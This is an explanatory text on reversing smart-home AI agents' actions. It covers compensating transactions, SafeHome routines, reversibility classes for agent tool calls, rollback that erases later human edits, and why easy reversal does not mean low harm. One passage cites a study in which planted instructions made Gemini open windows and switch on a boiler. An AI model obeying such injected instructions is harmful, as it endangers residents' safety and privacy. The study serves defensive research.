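Repairing the pipe is an example of compensation, a new action that makes up for an effect nobody can reverse. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) developed this idea for database transactions that last hours or days. An ordinary transaction usually locks the records it uses until it finishes, so a long one keeps other users waiting. A saga splits the long transaction into a series of shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and each releases its records when it finishes.

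The drawback is that other people can use the results of the early steps before the whole saga has succeeded. Each step T_i therefore has a compensating transaction C_i. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, T_j, C_j, …, C₂, C₁

In the second sequence, the saga stops after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

Garcia-Molina and Salem use airline reservations to explain why compensation can't just restore the old data. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Two other customers then book seats, making 43. If the saga fails, its compensating transaction has to subtract one, leaving 42, because writing back the original 40 would lose the other two bookings.

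*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* sets out the general principle that compensation should leave the effects of later, dependent transactions in place. The result may therefore differ from what would have happened if the original transaction had never run.

Somebody has to prepare the compensating steps in advance. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that a system recovering from a crash needs the program code for these steps, and they suggest storing it in the database with the data. A home agent has a similar problem because its session will be long over when Maria needs to undo its work, so it would have to leave the undo instructions on the hub when it saves the rule.

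Compensation can also fail partway. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each step idempotent, so that repeating it does not change the result. Setting a thermostat to 20 °C is idempotent, but raising the target by 8 degrees is not. If a hub lost the confirmation and sent the second command again, a target of 12 °C would become 28 °C. Microsoft also warns that compensation logic is hard to generalize because it depends on the application. Closing a window reverses opening it, but a system could not infer from the command "heating off" that someone should shut off the water after a hard frost.

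### All-or-nothing routines in SafeHome

A routine is a sequence of commands that a smart home runs together. *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a routine that closes a window and then turns on the air conditioner. If the window doesn't close, the cooled air escapes outside, and if the window closes but the air conditioner doesn't turn on, the house overheats.

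Routines can also interfere with each other. The researchers ran one routine that turned on a set of real smart devices and, shortly afterwards, another that turned them all off. In either order, the two routines should leave the devices all on or all off, but when they started close together, some devices could end up on and others off.

SafeHome is a program for the home hub that works through the devices' ordinary commands. It makes each routine atomic, so either all the required commands take effect or SafeHome undoes the ones that did and informs the user. It also makes sure that overlapping routines end with the same result as if they had run one after another. It does this by keeping a virtual lock for each device. A routine must obtain the locks for all its devices before it starts, but it can lend a lock to another routine while it doesn't need the device.

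Users can choose how strictly SafeHome separates routines. In the strictest mode, only one routine runs at a time. In the loosest, called eventual visibility, routines can overlap as long as the final state is right. When Ahsan and colleagues ran five routines for making breakfast and cleaning floors, the strictest mode took eight units of time and the loosest took three. Across their experiments, eventual visibility was up to 23 percent slower than current practice, which doesn't guarantee the final state.

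Users can also label each command in a routine "must" or "best-effort". In a routine for leaving home, locking the door might be a "must" and turning off the lights "best-effort". If a light doesn't respond, the door still locks. If the lock fails, SafeHome aborts the routine and turns the lights back on.

Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of commands are physically impossible to undo, such as running the sprinklers for 15 minutes or sounding a test alarm. In these cases SafeHome returns the device to its earlier state or runs an undo procedure that the user has written. It can switch the sprinklers off, for example, but neither method removes the water already on the lawn. For the heating, a user could write a procedure that sets the thermostat to 20 °C and sends a warning if the hallway is close to freezing.

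SafeHome undoes a routine only if the routine fails before it finishes, so it would not help the house in January. The heating rule sends one command, the thermostat carries it out, and the routine is complete at eight on Friday evening. SafeHome would be more useful if an agent's change stopped partway, such as when one rule of a pair runs and the other fails.

### Five classes of agent actions

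Before acting, an agent could also check whether it can undo the action. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The home examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Read the room temperature |
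| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user | Rename a rule |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Order a filter that the shop takes back for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Switch off the heating in winter |
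| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Send a camera recording to a stranger |

R3 explicitly includes changes to physical states and to access rights.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- The system has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent already has permission to restore that state, without help from another person.
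- Nobody outside the agent's control has seen, received or acted on the change.

Turning the thermostat off could meet the first two conditions if the hub has recorded the earlier setting, "heat at 20 °C", and the agent is allowed to send that command. It stops meeting the third once somebody reacts, for example when the grandmother plugs in an electric heater because her room is cold.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They labeled 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1, where a higher number means harder to undo. These draft labels may understate how hard the effects are to undo. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, the new rating matched the draft for 75 and was higher for 67. The review was not independent, since Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and mostly approved ratings that an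 AI had proposed.

A tool's name can be a poor guide to whether its action can be undone. In one experiment, researchers typed text into a web form, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When they used a rich-text editor instead of a plain text box, all three browsers lost the text. Similarly, turning a thermostat off is much easier to recover from if the model keeps frost protection active.

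Saving a rule is particularly easy to misclassify. The heating rule is restorable if the label covers only the stored text, because anyone with the right permission can delete it. It belongs in R3 if the label also covers what the rule will do in January. Waghmare and Sufi assign each call to the class of its most serious effect, but they warn that their tests do not show that the classifier can handle hidden automation that a call triggers.

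### Changes that people have made since

Restoring a whole earlier state can erase other people's later work, as with trial changes to a router or hub. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files. An agent edited a file, someone else sometimes made a later edit, and they then tried three ways of undoing the agent's work.

| Later edit | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
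|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In a different paragraph | Also erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Also erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

The results were the same for all four test files. The merge compares three versions of the file: before the agent's edit, just after it, and now.

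Trying to undo an agent's change can remove work that someone else did afterwards. In one database test, the agent created a table and another person added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted that person's row. Because this returned the database to its exact starting state, a check against that state would have counted the undo as a success. In a test with Git, the version-tracking program, the standard undo command removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's change in place.

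These were small, artificial examples in which people and agents took turns, so they don't show how often such losses occur. But residents of a home have plenty of time to make their own changes. Suppose the hub makes a full backup on 14 October, just before the agent saves the heating rule. In November, Maria sets her mother's bedroom to warm up at six and cancels a former cleaner's door code. If Maria restores the October backup in January, the agent's rule disappears, but her mother wakes up in a cold room. If the backup includes door codes, the cleaner can get in again.

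A safer method is to undo one setting at a time. Let a be the value before the agent's change, b the value the agent set, and c the current value:

- If c = b, restore a.
- If c ≠ b, leave the setting alone and ask.

Waghmare and Sufi safely reversed changes to individual database rows with an undo command that kept the newer value if somebody had since changed the same row. Similarly, when a routine is aborted, SafeHome keeps a later routine's setting if that routine has since used the same device.

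The table applies the method to four settings in Maria's home.

| Setting | Before the agent | Agent's change | Now | What the method does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-room target | 20 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C | Restores 20 °C |
| "Away heating" | No rule | Off after two hours | Off after one hour | Asks, because Maria has edited the rule |
| Mother's bedroom | Heat from 7:00 | None | Heat from 6:00 | Nothing, because the agent never changed it |
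| Old night schedule | On | Disabled | Disabled | Turns it back on |

The last row shows that an undo can create a conflict even when each setting passes the comparison. If Maria wrote a new night schedule in November to replace the one the agent had disabled, restoring the old one leaves the house with two, and they may send the thermostat different temperatures. The hub should therefore check for conflicts after an undo, just as it should after adding a rule.

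Someone may also want to keep a value that nobody has changed. Maria may have noticed that the living room was at 19 °C and decided to keep it that way. A record of approvals would help only if she had told the system.

Reversing a firmware update can cause similar losses. Even if anti-rollback protection allows a thermostat to return to an earlier version, restoring the settings saved with that version would erase any changes the residents have made to them since the update.

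### How little research covers rollback

Few studies of agents with lasting memory or stored state deal with how to undo changes. In their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. No work from before 2025 had a rollback mechanism, compared with 9.5 percent of those from 2026. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded, or what resources it required.

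The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but most of its search rounds targeted topics such as rollback and deletion, so the shortage probably isn't just a result of where the researchers looked.

The 27 works also cover three different tasks: reverting an agent's stored information, compensating for a partly finished piece of work, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. A household with a burst pipe would need research on the third task, and Ding and colleagues say the total almost certainly overstates how much of it there is.

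Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint can also make it repeat external actions it has already taken, according to research described in the survey. LangGraph similarly repeated finished work when it resumed paused runs in Khan's tests.

### What a snapshot cannot restore

A more capable agent would not remove the problem. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider what happens when a user changes a request while an agent is still working on it. If the agent has already taken a conflicting action that it must compensate for, some extra work is unavoidable. If the action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully meet the new request. These conclusions follow almost directly from the paper's definitions, but in practice they mean that developers can reduce how much has to be undone by changing the agent's tools. For example, a home agent that can save energy only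 by lowering the target temperature to 12 °C has less to undo than one that can switch the heating off.

Fokou (2026) is more optimistic, claiming in *PARALLAX* that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." Fokou's system saves the state of a file, configuration or database before an agent changes or deletes it, and restores the saved copy if the change proves harmful. Fokou makes an exception for effects on outside systems, such as sent emails, and recommends human approval for these irreversible actions.

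Restoring a saved snapshot can reasonably be expected to undo changes to files, partly because a computer can store everything that matters about a file. In a home, an "off" command changes both the thermostat's setting and the temperature of the water in the pipes. Loading Friday's snapshot on Sunday restores the setting, but it does not itself warm the hallway to the 20 °C recorded on Friday.

Some changes to a device's own electronics cannot be undone. If a firmware update blows a fuse as part of anti-rollback protection, no saved copy can restore it. An agent with permission to install updates could therefore make a permanent change with one tool call, without affecting anything outside the device.

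### Easy to reverse but still harmful

Ease of reversal is a poor measure of harm, as shown by the 2025 study in which planted instructions made Gemini operate devices in a home. Nassi and colleagues rated each attack separately for its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects, on a scale from negligible to critical. They defined an operational effect as minor if the user could easily reverse it. They rated opening a window as operationally minor but severe for safety, two levels higher, because a burglar could climb in. Switching on the boiler was also operationally minor, but moderate for safety.

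These ratings are the researchers' judgments about deliberate attacks, but the same difference applies to mistakes. Closing a window takes one command, however long it has been open, but the harm depends on what happens before someone sends it.

In each row of the table for the heating example, Maria reverses the rule's action by sending "heat to 20 °C". The figures assume −10 °C outside and the same house and boiler as before. They leave out the extra heat needed to melt any ice.

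| Time without heating | Temperature of the house | Time to return to 20 °C | Pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18.5 °C | 3 hours | Safe |
| 16 hours | 10 °C | 16 hours | Probably safe |
| 44 hours | 0 °C | 28 hours | At risk |
| 60 hours | −3 °C | 31 hours | Some may have burst |

Nassi and colleagues suggest that assistants notify users of completed actions and offer a button to reverse them, for example to close the windows again. The button would help someone who sees the message in time, but it would be less useful for a stored rule, which may fire when everyone is asleep or on a plane. The researchers left such remedies out when they recalculated the risks, because a remedy does not prevent the attack.

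Some irreversible actions are harmless, such as watering a lawn or brewing coffee. An agent that considered only reversibility might ask for permission to run the sprinklers but unlock the front door at night without asking, since it could lock the door again in a second. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility should complement an assessment of severity, not replace it, because even an action with a known remedy can do serious harm before anyone applies the remedy.

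To assess a rule before saving it, an agent would therefore have to estimate how long a mistake could go unnoticed and how much damage it could do in that period. For the heating rule, that period is the family's longest winter absence, which could easily be two weeks.
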